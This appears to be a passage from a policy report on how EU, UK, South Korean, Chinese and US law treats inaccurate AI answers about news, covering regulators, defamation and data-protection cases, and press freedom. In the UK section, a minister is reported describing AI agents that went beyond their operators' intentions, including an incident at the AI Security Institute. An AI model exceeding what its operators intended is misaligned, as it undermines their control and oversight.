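Germany's federal government planned to give most enforcement of the AI Act to the Federal Network Agency, which also enforces the Digital Services Act there. The states objected in a joint submission (Länder, 2025), arguing that the constitution makes media regulation their responsibility and that it must be independent of government, whereas the Network Agency has to follow ministers' instructions. They wanted the state media authorities to enforce Article 50 for media, along with some of the Act's bans and the rule on systems for influencing elections.

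The argument about independence is strong, because an agency that takes instructions from ministers shouldn't decide which news sites have labelled their political articles properly. The states' claim that their existing powers already overlap with the AI Act is convincing for text about public affairs, since online publishers already have duties of transparency and care, but strained for the ban on social scoring. Social scoring systems rate people by their behaviour and then treat them unfairly. The states compared that ban with their own ban on discrimination by media intermediaries, which protects journalistic services from unfair ranking.

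Commercial broadcasters' associations supported the states. Busch and Oster did too, in *Verantwortung digitaler Intermediäre für Inhalte und Medienvielfalt*, an opinion that the media authorities published in April 2026.

The states largely won. In an answer recorded in the Bayerischer Landtag's *Anfragen zum Plenum zur Plenarsitzung am 17.06.2026* (2026), the Bavarian government says the federal law contains an opening clause for media. The states' draft Digital Media State Treaty uses this clause to name the media authorities as supervisors. Schleswig-Holsteinischer Landtag papers describe this as an exception to mostly federal oversight of AI.

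This may matter less for assistants than the dispute suggested. The July amendments put the AI Office in sole charge of systems such as ChatGPT and Google's AI Overviews, and the exceptions listed in CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* don't include media. The German authorities would then mainly supervise publishers and broadcasters that use AI. Radio stations worry about the burden, and in June the states asked the Commission to take account of radio and of media with editorial responsibility when it interprets Article 50.

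### What the UK's AI Security Institute tests

The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act. Its main AI body is the AI Security Institute (AISI), which the government founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It describes itself as a research organisation within government and tests the most advanced models, often in cooperation with the companies that make them.

The AI Security Institute's priorities have been consistent. Its *Fourth progress report* (2024) lists tests of cyber skills, chemistry and biology, safeguards, and systems that act autonomously. In *Artificial intelligence update*, a statement to Parliament in September 2026, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), said that the length of cyber tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. Narayan also described AI agents that had gone beyond their operators' intentions, including in an incident at the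 Institute. These concerns are very different from a wrong answer about photo identification.

AISI also can't order a company to do anything. *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, points out that AISI is not a regulator. Companies cooperate voluntarily, so AISI isn't guaranteed to see a model before release or hear about incidents, and a company need not act when AISI disagrees with the company's safety assessment.

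The MPs list ten gaps in the UK's framework. The first is that nobody has defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable, and an accuracy regulator would face the same problem. The MPs also suggest a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, which could cover errors about elections if Parliament defined harm to include losing the chance to vote.

### Whether the UK plans an AI law

The government's programme for the current session of Parliament, announced on 13 May 2026, contained no separate AI bill (Jones, 2026, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*). In October, Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary" (Cabinet Office, 2026, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*). The measures announced with that promise concerned cyber defence and loss of control over autonomous systems.

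A week later the government tabled an AI amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says further regulations and a consultation with industry would follow. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) criticises the amendment for giving ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and make them test their models. Smith says the bill could cover a developer as a critical supplier to, for example, an energy company.

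Such a clause could let the state compel access to models, which AISI cannot do. But the clause is meant to protect essential services from cyber risks, and using it to examine answers about politics would go well beyond that purpose.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, and the Ministry of Science and ICT enforces it. Providers must tell users when a product relies on generative AI and label its output. Providers of the largest models must also assess and reduce risks, and large foreign companies must appoint a representative in the country.

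South Korea's AI law has stricter duties for "high-impact" AI in fields such as health care, hiring, lending and transport, but not news. Like the EU, South Korea regulates how companies present ordinary AI answers more than whether the answers are true. China's rules, by contrast, require providers to make generated content more accurate. The maximum fine under the South Korean law is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least a year. South Korea's example suggests that giving one ministry responsibility for AI doesn't by itself produce a rule about news.

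### Technical skill and editorial judgment

AI bodies have skills that media regulators would struggle to build quickly. Their staff can ask a model thousands of questions, vary the wording automatically and, with enough access, determine whether an error came from the search or the model.

AISI and the AI Office would need to change their usual method for news. They focus on what a model can do, and prefer to test it before release. Errors about news depend on the whole product on a particular day, including the pages its search finds, so testing the model alone would miss many of them. Tests before release also can't cover events that haven't happened yet, so an accuracy regulator would have to keep testing for as long as the product was in use.

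An AI body would also need editorial judgment. An engineer can check whether an answer gives the right polling date, but deciding whether missing context makes a true sentence misleading is much closer to what Ofcom does with broadcasts. The body could hire journalists for this, or ask election officials to write the questions and mark the answers.

The lack of a mandate is harder to fix. AISI is part of the government, so it would have a conflict of interest if it graded answers about ministers' policies. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* opposes making AISI a regulator because this would threaten its standing as a trusted technical body. That concern is reasonable while AISI depends on companies' goodwill for access. If Parliament made access compulsory, goodwill would matter less, but the conflict of interest would remain.

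So AI bodies are better placed to help design and run accuracy tests than to decide what counts as an accurate answer about politics.

### The test case under AI law

If the voter had asked ChatGPT in an EU country, OpenAI would have met Article 50 by making clear that the voter was using an AI system and by marking the text as AI-generated. The false statement about photo identification would not breach Article 15, even after December 2027, because ChatGPT isn't a high-risk system.

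Anyone can complain under the AI Act, and a national authority can ask the AI Office to act. Under the 2026 amendments, the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will, so its reply could come after the election, which is a week away. If a local news site had copied the answer without checking or labelling it, the authority that enforces Article 50 for media could object to the missing label but would need another law to object to the false advice.

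In the UK, AISI couldn't order OpenAI to correct the answer. AISI's researchers might be able to find out why the assistant contradicted the report it linked to, if OpenAI chose to give them access. The South Korean ministry would first check whether the answer was labelled as AI-generated.

None of these laws gives the broadcaster a right to accurate attribution. The candidate whom the assistant calls a convicted fraudster can't get damages under the AI Act and would have to rely on data protection or defamation law.

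## Data protection, defamation and consumer law

Data protection and defamation law protect people from false statements about themselves, while consumer law protects customers from companies that exaggerate what their products can do. A single false answer does not break any rule in the Digital Services Act or the AI Act, but one about a person or company can be enough for a lawsuit or a complaint to a data protection authority.

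### The right to accurate personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable living person. Article 5(1)(d) requires companies to keep this information accurate and to take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct what is wrong. Article 16 gives people the right to have errors about themselves corrected.

The Vienna-based privacy group noyb has tried to enforce these rules against OpenAI. In 2024 it complained that ChatGPT had given the wrong date of birth for someone. OpenAI replied that it couldn't correct the date and could only block certain prompts, according to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*. A language model doesn't store a date of birth as an entry that an engineer could edit, and blocking questions about a person removes true answers as well as false ones.

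noyb's second complaint was for Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who is not a public figure and has never faced a criminal accusation. When Holmen asked ChatGPT who he was, it replied that he had murdered two of his sons and received a 21-year prison sentence. It combined this invention with his real home town and the correct number of sons. In noyb's *Complaint* (2025), filed in March of that year, the group asked Norway's data protection authority to fine OpenAI and make it delete the output and adjust the model. It also wanted OpenAI to notify everyone who had received the output, much as a broadcaster corrects a mistake on air.

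OpenAI warns users that ChatGPT can be wrong. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Norway*, noyb dismisses the warning as a "tiny disclaimer" and treats it as an admission that ChatGPT can't meet the accuracy principle. *Norway* puts the maximum fine at 4% of worldwide turnover. Under Article 5(1)(d), accuracy depends on the purpose for which a company uses the data, so OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT exists to generate plausible text, not to keep records about people. That argument gets weaker as more people use ChatGPT to look things up.

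No regulator has decided Holmen's case. noyb filed in Norway partly because it expected "protection by inaction" from the Irish authority, and it argued that OpenAI's Dublin office was a formality. But the Irish authority had taken the lead by the end of June 2025, and noyb (2025) lists the complaint as still pending 20 months after filing. ChatGPT had already stopped repeating the story, probably because a product update let it search the web rather than because of the complaint.

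The UK kept the accuracy principle after leaving the EU. Its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, said in a 2024 consultation that the required accuracy depends on how people will use a model. A tool that helps game designers invent plots needn't be accurate, but one that summarises customers' complaints must be. An assistant that answers questions about the news is closer to the second example.

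### Walters v. OpenAI

Mark Walters, an American radio host and gun-rights advocate, brought one of the first defamation cases over a chatbot's answer. A journalist, Frederick Riehl, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving a gun-rights foundation. ChatGPT falsely replied that the suit accused Walters of embezzling the foundation's money. Riehl was suspicious, and within 90 minutes he knew that ChatGPT had made up the accusation.

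Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* explains why a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial in May 2025. A statement is defamatory in Georgia only if a reasonable reader would take it as "actual facts", and Riehl had seen the warnings and knew that ChatGPT invented things. Walters also offered no evidence of what a careful publisher would have done differently. The judge refused to hold that releasing a program known to make mistakes was negligent in itself, because OpenAI would then be liable for every error, however careful it was. As a public figure, Walters also had to prove "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the risk. He also admitted that he had suffered no loss.

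The ruling leaves open how far disclaimers alone protect an AI company. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) mentions both the disclaimers and Riehl's admission that he didn't believe the answer. Goldman points out that if the disclaimers alone were enough, lawsuits of this kind would be pointless. A voter who trusts an assistant is in a very different position from a journalist who doubts it. Goldman also worries about the court's reliance on industry practice, because OpenAI is large enough to set the standard by which courts would judge it.

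*One year on, what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations* (Tedone, 2026) mentions no appeal in the case. Tedone expects a similar claim to struggle in England, where the claimant must show that the statement caused or is likely to cause serious harm to their reputation, which is difficult if only one person saw it and didn't believe it. English courts would also have to decide who, if anyone, publishes an AI answer. But she thinks disclaimers may count for less as people come to trust AI more.

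### Two American cases with stronger facts

Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, says it lost customers because of Google's AI. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that people cancelled contracts in late 2024 after reading in Google search results that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales. The attorney general had never sued it. Wolf River sued Google in a state court in March 2025, and no court appears to have ruled on the merits.

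If Wolf River can prove the cancellations, it has readers who believed the statement and a financial loss, both of which Walters lacked. A business that isn't a public figure also generally has to prove only negligence, not actual malice.

Robby Starbuck, an activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, sued Google in Delaware in October 2025, alleging that its Bard chatbot falsely accused him of sexual assault and linked him to a white supremacist. On 24 July 2026 Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss the case, according to Claims Journal (2026). At that stage a court asks only whether the claim could succeed if the allegations are true, and Adams relied on ordinary defamation precedents. She left the new questions for later, including Starbuck's theory that Google deliberately biased the model against him, which he bases on the chatbot's own output. Adams said it was too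 early to rule out that an AI tool could understand its own programming.

Starbuck had earlier sued Meta because its chatbot falsely placed him at the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol. They settled in August 2025, with Starbuck agreeing to advise Meta on political bias in its AI. A private lawsuit can therefore influence how an assistant treats politics without any regulator or judge deciding what is accurate.

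### German courts and false AI statements

Claimants have done better in Germany, partly because they sought court orders rather than money. A German court can order a company to stop making a false statement without finding the company at fault, so these claimants can avoid the issue on which Walters lost.

In August 2025 Grok's account on X claimed that Campact, a German campaign group, got a large share of its income from the federal government. Campact denied receiving any state money. On 23 September the Hamburg regional court (*Landgericht*, or LG) banned the claim. LG Hamburg's *Beschluss vom 23.09.2025* (2025) records that Grok's operator submitted no evidence for it. The judges held that the operator had adopted Grok's statements by presenting them on its account. They added that users would give the statements particular weight because Grok described them as based on facts.

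The court dealt with this error about public affairs within seven weeks of the post. But Grok had posted the error publicly, where Campact could find it. The court did not examine the same post's claims about the funding of four other organisations.

The Munich ruling against Google in May 2026 concerned two related publishing companies. In January 2026 someone searched for one company's name with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The AI Overview answered yes and described subscription traps and frequent name changes. It had confused the publishers with unrelated firms. Its first source was a law firm's warning that didn't mention the publishers.

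Google argued that readers could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. LG München I rejected this defence in its *Endurteil v. 28.05.2026* (2026) because the overview made sense on its own and gave no hint that it might be unreliable. The judges compared the overview's users to people who read only a newspaper's front page, and noted that the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link. In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) considers the falsehood ordinary but the court's theory of liability unusual.

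The court didn't decide whether Google's duty to check an overview begins only after a complaint, because the publishers had already complained. It said that after a complaint Google can't limit itself to obvious violations, since it can compare the overview with the linked pages. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a law firm's analysis, suggests that this duty may matter more in practice than whose statement the overview is. A duty to compare answers with their sources after a complaint would catch many of the errors the EBU's journalists found.

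The order bans a list of claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. It isn't final, and Connor reports for Deutsche Welle that Google said it would appeal.

Four days later a Berlin court took a different view of AI summaries. In LG Berlin II's *52 O 62/26 eV* (2026), a perfume company objected to AI content about imitations of its scents. According to Grünecker, the judges thought users understand such text as a summary of other people's websites and refused to treat it as the search company's own commercial communication. The Berlin case was about trademarks and unfair competition, not a false accusation, so the two rulings conflict less than they seem to, though a higher court may still have to choose between them.

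### The Frankfurt ruling on AI Overviews

In September 2025 a Frankfurt court considered a Google AI Overview that named nobody. A group of doctors complained that it wrongly described penis enlargement surgery as severing the hidden part of the penis, when surgeons cut only the ligaments that hold it. The doctors relied on competition law, which forbids a dominant firm from unreasonably obstructing other businesses.

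The surgeons lost. According to PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons' AI Overview lawsuit*, the judges read the overview as a whole and found it "ultimately not false", because the next lines explained the procedure correctly. But they thought an objectively false AI Overview could amount to unreasonable obstruction. heise online's *Lawsuit against Google AI* says the judges left open whether the text was Google's own statement, while PPC Land describes them as sceptical of Google's attempt to disclaim it.

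The ruling's reasoning is useful because it could apply to false statements that defame no one. But it works only against dominant firms, and readers can't use it. Interface calls the ruling a "powerful weapon" for news outlets, which seems too strong, because the claimants lost and an outlet would still have to show that an error seriously obstructed its business.

### Consumer law and promises of accuracy

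Consumer law deals mainly with what companies promise. In the UK, a business may not mislead consumers in a way likely to change their decision about a product, such as whether to subscribe. Since April 2025 the CMA has been able to decide such cases without going to court and fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. It could use this power against OpenAI or Anthropic, whereas its conduct requirements for search bind only Google.

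A wrong answer about politics probably doesn't breach consumer law, because the decisions it might affect, such as whether to take identification to a polling station, aren't decisions about a product. To act, the CMA would need to find a misleading claim in the company's marketing, for example that its assistant gives reliable news.

American authorities have brought cases over companies' claims about the accuracy of their AI products. In 2024 the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals an AI tool for summarising patients' records and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" below one in 100,000. The state alleged that the figure was probably wrong. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no fine, but agreed to explain how it calculates such figures. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, ordered Workado to stop advertising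 its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate without evidence; a test had found it to be 53% accurate.

Both companies got into trouble because they published an accuracy figure. A company that publishes none and warns users about mistakes faces much less legal risk, so consumer law on its own discourages the disclosure that an accuracy regulator would want. Consumer law would be more useful if another law required companies to publish error rates, because consumer authorities could then punish companies that published false ones.

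State officials can also stretch consumer law to cover political answers they dislike. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, demanded information from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta after some chatbots ranked Donald Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. Bailey suggested that the answers might be deceptive business practices. Such a ranking is an opinion, so it can't be tested for accuracy.

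### Errors that harm nobody in particular

Most of the errors researchers have found give nobody a legal claim. For example, Copilot left Sweden out of NATO, and Gemini misstated the ban on disposable vapes. Nobody can sue for defamation over either error, and neither involves personal data.

Even when an error concerns a person, that person may have little reason to use their right to have it corrected. The AI Overviews that still named Olaf Scholz as German chancellor arguably contained inaccurate personal data about him. Scholz could ask Google for a correction, but the people misled by the answer could not.

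Lawsuits also encourage companies to focus on subjects where they might have to pay damages. Heise online reports that Google has cut AI answers on sensitive topics such as medicine and finance, sometimes to below 1%, to reduce its risk. Companies face no comparable legal risk for giving a wrong polling date, although that error may do more damage to an election.

### The test case and its variant

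The candidate appears only in the variant, where the assistant also invents a fraud conviction.

| | Voter | Broadcaster | Candidate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data protection | No claim | No claim | Can demand correction |
| Defamation and similar rights | No claim | Possible, especially in Germany | Strong in Germany, harder in England and the US |
| Consumer law | Only if the company's marketing was misleading | No claim | No claim |

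The broadcaster has a better argument under defamation law than under most other laws, because the false attribution is a statement about the broadcaster itself. The Munich publishers could sue because the AI Overview named them. The broadcaster would still have to persuade a German court that the attribution damages its standing. In England, a commercial broadcaster would have to show serious financial loss, which one wrong answer is unlikely to cause.

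The candidate can ask the AI company to correct the false claim about a conviction, but under the GDPR the company normally has a month to respond and the election is a week away. An urgent application to a German court is more promising. The Hamburg judges decided without a hearing, and the Munich judges accepted emailed copies of the AI Overviews as evidence although Google wouldn't confirm that it had displayed them. Still, the Frankfurt decision took six weeks from the application, and the Munich one came four months after the false answers appeared.

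An American candidate would usually count as a public figure and have to prove actual malice, which might be easier if the company had ignored a clear warning. In England, the candidate would have to show serious harm, which would take evidence that enough voters saw and believed the claim. The company may be the only one that knows how many did.

All this depends on the candidate finding out, and a voter who believes the accusation may vote for someone else without mentioning it. Even if a court acts in time, its order will cover the invented conviction but not the error about the voting rule, so the assistant can go on telling people that they need no identification.

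## Press freedom and state judgments about accuracy

When a court bans a false claim that someone was convicted of fraud, it settles one disputed fact at the request of the person harmed. A regulator responsible for the overall accuracy of AI answers about news would have to choose which answers to examine, and many of those would be about the government of the day. Critics fear that a body with the power to decide which news is true will end up applying that power to politics.

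### Why ruling on news means ruling on politics

The rule about photo identification is easy to check, because a law sets it and an electoral authority publishes it. The voter might then ask whether the rule stops poor people from voting, and any government that introduced the rule has an interest in the answer. Copilot's answer about Donald Trump's tariffs raises the same problem. A regulator would have had to decide whether the economists' criticism was strong enough to show that the White House's explanation was inaccurate, and an American regulator whose head owed the job to Trump would have had an obvious reason to say no.

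Readers can turn to other newspapers after a bad ruling against one, but a bad ruling against ChatGPT could change the answer for everyone who asks it the question. The free speech group FIRE argues in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that without constitutional protection for AI output, the US government would have "almost limitless power" over what AI systems may tell people. The digital rights group EFF gives the example of a government that bans chatbots for criticising it.

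The accuracy standard could also be extended to newspapers. In UK Parliament's *The future of news*, a House of Lords committee suggested that technology companies that summarise the news are increasingly acting as publishers "and may need to be regulated as such". If the state may check the accuracy of one kind of publisher, a future minister can argue that it should be able to check the others. The committee also noted that some news publishers were trying out chatbots based on their own journalism, so a rule on AI answers about news might apply to parts of the press as soon as it took effect.

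Some US states have passed laws requiring social media companies to report how they deal with misinformation and hate speech. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press opposed California's version partly because similar rules in New York would also cover news organisations' websites.

### How rules on AI answers can protect the press

AI assistants compete with newspapers and broadcasters, but they also rewrite those organisations' work and attribute the result to them. Gemini, for example, falsely listed the broadcaster SVT among Viktor Orbán's critics, and SVT had no control over this. A rule against such false attributions restricts what an AI company says about a news organisation without limiting the organisation's own reporting.

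An official can also check an attribution without deciding whether the claim is true. If the broadcaster in the test case had been wrong and the assistant had accurately repeated the error, the answer would still pass this check.

This reply works well for attribution and for testing whether answers match their sources. It doesn't justify a power to rule that an answer is false when the assistant has reported its sources correctly. It also doesn't fully answer the concern that the standard could spread to newspapers, since they rewrite one another's stories too. A legislator could limit that risk by applying the duty only to text that software generates on request and nobody edits.

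### What Article 10 allows

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds the UK and all EU countries, protects the right to receive information as well as to impart it. A user can therefore rely on Article 10 even if a machine has no rights. A state may restrict the right only through a clear law, for one of the aims the article lists, and only as far as is "necessary in a democratic society". The European Court of Human Rights takes this to mean that the restriction must meet a pressing social need and be proportionate to it.

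Accurate news isn't on the list of aims, but a government could rely on the protection of other people's rights, which arguably include the right to vote.

The European Court of Human Rights has been sceptical of punishing people for false news, even about elections. In 1999 a Ukrainian lawyer, Sergiy Salov, handed out a few copies of a forged newspaper which reported that the president had died during the election campaign. A Ukrainian court gave him a suspended prison sentence of five years. The European court ruled in 2005 that the sentence violated Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights. It said Article 10 doesn't forbid people to pass on information they strongly suspect is untrue.

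The European Court of Human Rights has accepted much stricter rules for broadcasters. In 2022 it upheld Moldova's decision to revoke the licence of NIT, a television channel whose news bulletins had repeatedly favoured one party. Moldova's rules protected pluralism, and its regulator had tried milder penalties first.

An AI company resembles NIT in its reach, but it has no licence, and its users choose the subject. The court doesn't appear to have decided a case about an AI assistant. A duty to test answers about elections and publish the test results would probably survive a legal challenge, because it doesn't forbid any statement and it serves the right to vote. A power to ban particular claims about politics would be much harder to defend.

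### Whether AI output is speech under the First Amendment

American law gives the state less room to judge accuracy. The First Amendment bars the government from abridging the freedom of speech, and the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) that false statements don't lose this protection merely because they are false. A law that targets speech because of its content usually faces strict scrutiny and rarely survives it, because the government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

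The first court to consider whether the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output didn't decide. Megan Garcia had sued Character Technologies after her teenage son killed himself following long conversations with one of its chatbots. Judge Anne Conway concluded in 2025 that the court was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech", according to Courthouse News. The Free Speech Center reports that she did let the company rely on its users' right to receive that output. The parties settled in January 2026. *The Listener's First Amendment* notes that no appeal court has therefore reviewed the question. The court in the Walters case, by contrast, had treated ChatGPT's answer much like a publisher's statement.

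Those who want First Amendment protection for AI output make two main arguments. Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, argues that listeners have a right to encounter ideas from any source, and that companies make expressive choices when they select training data and set limits on a model. At a Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026) discussion in September, Barthold, who now works for the technology industry group NetChoice, compared an AI assistant to Aristotle, whom Americans have the right to read even though a dead philosopher has no First Amendment rights.

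*Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* (Lyons, 2026) also concludes that many outputs are protected speech. The argument about listeners seems the stronger of the two. A company may choose how politely its assistant disagrees with people, but it didn't choose to give a voter the wrong identification rule, and would presumably be reluctant to call that mistake an editorial decision. Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised a similar doubt in a 2024 social media case, asking whether a company that leaves moderation to an AI tool has made an expressive choice.

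At the same discussion, Megan Iorio of EPIC, a privacy group, took a middle position. Iorio thinks that some of what developers do is expressive and much of it isn't, and that telling the two apart will be the hard part. That seems right, and it means a legislator can't yet know how much of an accuracy law courts would uphold.

### Process duties in American courts

Under a process duty, the regulator never rules on an individual answer. A state can still lose in court, because American courts treat an order to publish information as compelled speech. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three standards.

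| Standard | When a court uses it | What the government must show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strict scrutiny | Laws that dictate the content of non-commercial speech | A compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law |
| Intermediate scrutiny | Commercial speech | A substantial interest, directly advanced, with no more regulation than necessary |
| *Zauderer* review | Compelled commercial disclosures that are factual and uncontroversial | A reasonable link to a substantial interest and no undue burden |

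A 2022 California law required large social media companies to report twice a year on whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech and misinformation, what their policies on them were, and how many posts they had acted on. It did not require companies to adopt a definition or remove any post. The state called the law a transparency measure, and a lower court agreed. On appeal, the Ninth Circuit held in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) that the reports would make companies reveal their opinions on fiercely disputed subjects. It applied strict scrutiny and found that the law would probably fail that test.

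The judges suggested that a narrower law might tell consumers enough by requiring a company to disclose whether it moderated a category of content, without defining the category, or to publish a sample of removed posts. They made clear that they were not saying such a law would be constitutional.

California has done better so far with a law that requires AI developers to publish summaries of their training data. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI's request to block it. Bernal thought the disclosures were probably commercial speech because they helped people compare products, but he applied intermediate scrutiny rather than the most lenient standard and warned that xAI might still win. The case is on appeal. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech group, supports California in its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), arguing that governments need substantial leeway to require accurate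 information about commercial products.

Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts about a product and not to make companies judge contested issues in the government's terms. For news answers, this advice would favour figures such as the share of links that lead to a real page or the share of election dates that match the official calendar. A duty to report how often an assistant spreads "misinformation" would closely resemble the law that California lost.

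xAI has sued Colorado, claiming that a state law against AI discrimination would force it to redesign its model to fit the state's views on fairness and race (JURIST, *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*). A court suspended enforcement in April (Bloomberg Government, *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*, 2026). A company could make the same argument against a law that required it to retrain a model whose political answers scored badly.

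Even a disclosure requirement can fail under the First Amendment. Montana required campaigns to disclose deepfakes in election material, but in September a federal judge ruled for a political committee accused of breaking that law, Hansen reports in *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*.

### Does a process duty avoid the objection?

These rulings don't bind European regulators, but the judges' reasoning is still worth taking seriously. An accuracy test needs a list of questions and an answer key. If a poor score only appears in a published table, users can look at the questions and disagree. If it leads to a fine, the company has a strong incentive to train its model to match the key. The key then works as an instruction about what to say, even though the regulator has never ruled on any answer.

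The danger depends on what the answer key contains. Questions about polling dates, identification rules or the contents of a cited article leave little room for political choice, while a question such as "Who started the war?" leaves a great deal. Restricting the test to the first kind of question would keep officials away from political judgments, but it would miss many serious errors, including most of those about missing context.

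Australia's experience suggests that a process duty also has trouble winning political support. The government withdrew its 2024 misinformation bill, which was mostly a process duty in form. The bill would have let the media regulator, ACMA, monitor platforms and make them keep records about false content, according to ABC News' *Australia withdraws a misinformation bill after critics compare it to censorship*. ACMA could also have set standards for platforms if voluntary codes failed, but it couldn't have ordered a platform to delete an ordinary user's post. The bill exempted professional news.

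The bill still depended on a definition of misinformation, which covered content that was verifiably false or misleading and likely to contribute to serious harm, for example to an election or to public health. The Daily Aus' *Federal Government decides to abandon misinformation bill* reports that platforms risked fines of up to 5% of global revenue. A platform unsure whether a post met the definition would have been safer removing it. The opposition's spokesman, David Coleman, also objected that the minister could personally order investigations and hearings (BNN Bloomberg (2024)). The opposition and the Greens opposed the bill, and the government withdrew it in November 2024.

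Coleman's complaint about the minister was valid, and better drafting could have addressed it. "Censorship" exaggerated what the bill allowed, but the fines gave companies an incentive to remove too much content.

A hostile regulator can misuse even a duty unrelated to truth. In 2021 the Hungarian station Klubrádió, a critic of Orbán's government, lost its frequency after the country's Media Council refused to renew its licence. The council's main grounds were minor breaches, including late reports on programme quotas. An AI company could face similar treatment over a missing test report if the government disliked its answers.

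A duty to test for accuracy therefore weakens the press freedom objection but does not remove it. The objection is weakest when the test questions have settled answers, someone outside government writes them, and the penalty is for failing to test honestly rather than for a bad score.

### Truth requirements in China and the United States

Where the same rules cover accuracy and politics, as in China, accurate content can still get a company into trouble. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require providers to take effective measures to make generated content more accurate and reliable. This is a duty of effort, weaker than an earlier draft's requirement that the content be true and accurate. A European law could contain a similar clause, but the first clause of the same article requires providers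 to uphold the "Core Socialist Values" (Cyberspace Administration of China), and the same body enforces both. An honest account of the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square would satisfy the accuracy clause but cause a company serious trouble under the values clause.

In July 2025 President Trump signed an order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that applies only to AI models bought by federal agencies. Its first principle, "truth-seeking", is that models should answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. An accuracy regulator would want much the same. The second, "ideological neutrality", is that models should not favour ideological dogmas. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as one, so the president had decided in advance which side of a political argument was dogma.

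The order is much milder than the Chinese rules. A company can refuse the contract, criticise the president and sell the same model to everyone else. It can also meet part of the neutrality principle by disclosing the instructions it gives the model. A government also has more freedom as a customer than as a regulator. But few companies will want to maintain separate models for officials and the public, so the terms of large contracts may influence what ordinary users read.

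In both countries the demand for accuracy came with a demand about politics, which is a reason to write an accuracy duty so narrowly that a later government would have to change the law to misuse it. The two demands don't always go together. Ofcom, for example, has enforced due accuracy on British television for over twenty years without becoming a political censor.

Ofcom's Online Information Advisory Committee argues in its October report that an open society can't eliminate false information without ceasing to be open. The committee acknowledges the danger, quoting warnings about hostile states from the head of MI6 and other officials. It prefers action against specific harms to specific people, such as fraud and foreign interference. Losing the chance to vote because an AI assistant misstated the voter identification rules also seems to be a specific harm, although the committee doesn't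 list it.

### Refusals under political pressure

Companies can also respond to pressure by having their assistants say less. The clearest evidence comes from China. *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China*, published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2026, compared Chinese and foreign models on 145 political questions. The Chinese models refused much more often, gave shorter answers and were less accurate. The gap shrank on less sensitive questions, so weaker technology can't be the whole explanation. All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but this difference was smaller than the gap between Chinese and foreign models. The study can't prove that regulation caused the refusals, a limitation acknowledged in the paper, but regulation seems the most likely cause.

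When the Chinese models did answer, they sometimes disputed the premise of the question, left out essential facts or invented others, according to CEIAS, a research institute on Asia. These problems are harder for users to notice than a refusal, after which they at least know to look elsewhere.

Restrictive speech laws may also affect people in freer countries. Fortune (2026) reports on a test by the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions. The researchers, working from Australia, gave ten models the same political prompts about five countries with restrictive speech laws, such as Saudi Arabia and Thailand, and five freer countries. American models sometimes behaved as if the restrictions applied to users outside the countries that imposed them. The researchers call this "censorship-by-proxy".

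There is less evidence from democracies. In February 2024 an Indian minister said Gemini had broken the law with an answer about whether the prime minister, Narendra Modi, was a fascist. The following month Google said it was restricting Gemini's answers to questions about India's coming election. But it had announced in December 2023 that it would limit answers about major elections in 2024, so the minister's complaint may have changed little. In Germany, AI Overviews on politics also seemed to become rarer after media groups complained, but AlgorithmWatch couldn't establish why.

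Most claims about the effects of lawsuits are predictions. The Free Speech Center expects developers facing broad liability to restrict some of the information that users find most useful. Google's reported cuts to AI answers on medicine and finance are consistent with that prediction.

When a chatbot refuses to answer a question about the news, the harm to the user depends on where they look next. Someone who asks whether a story about a bombed monastery is true, and gets no answer, may go back to the social media post that made them ask. The chatbots in NPR and NewsGuard's test were good at correcting such stories, so a law that made companies afraid to let their chatbots answer would remove some of the most useful answers along with the bad ones. Refusals also help whoever benefits when a question goes unanswered, which on political subjects is often the government.

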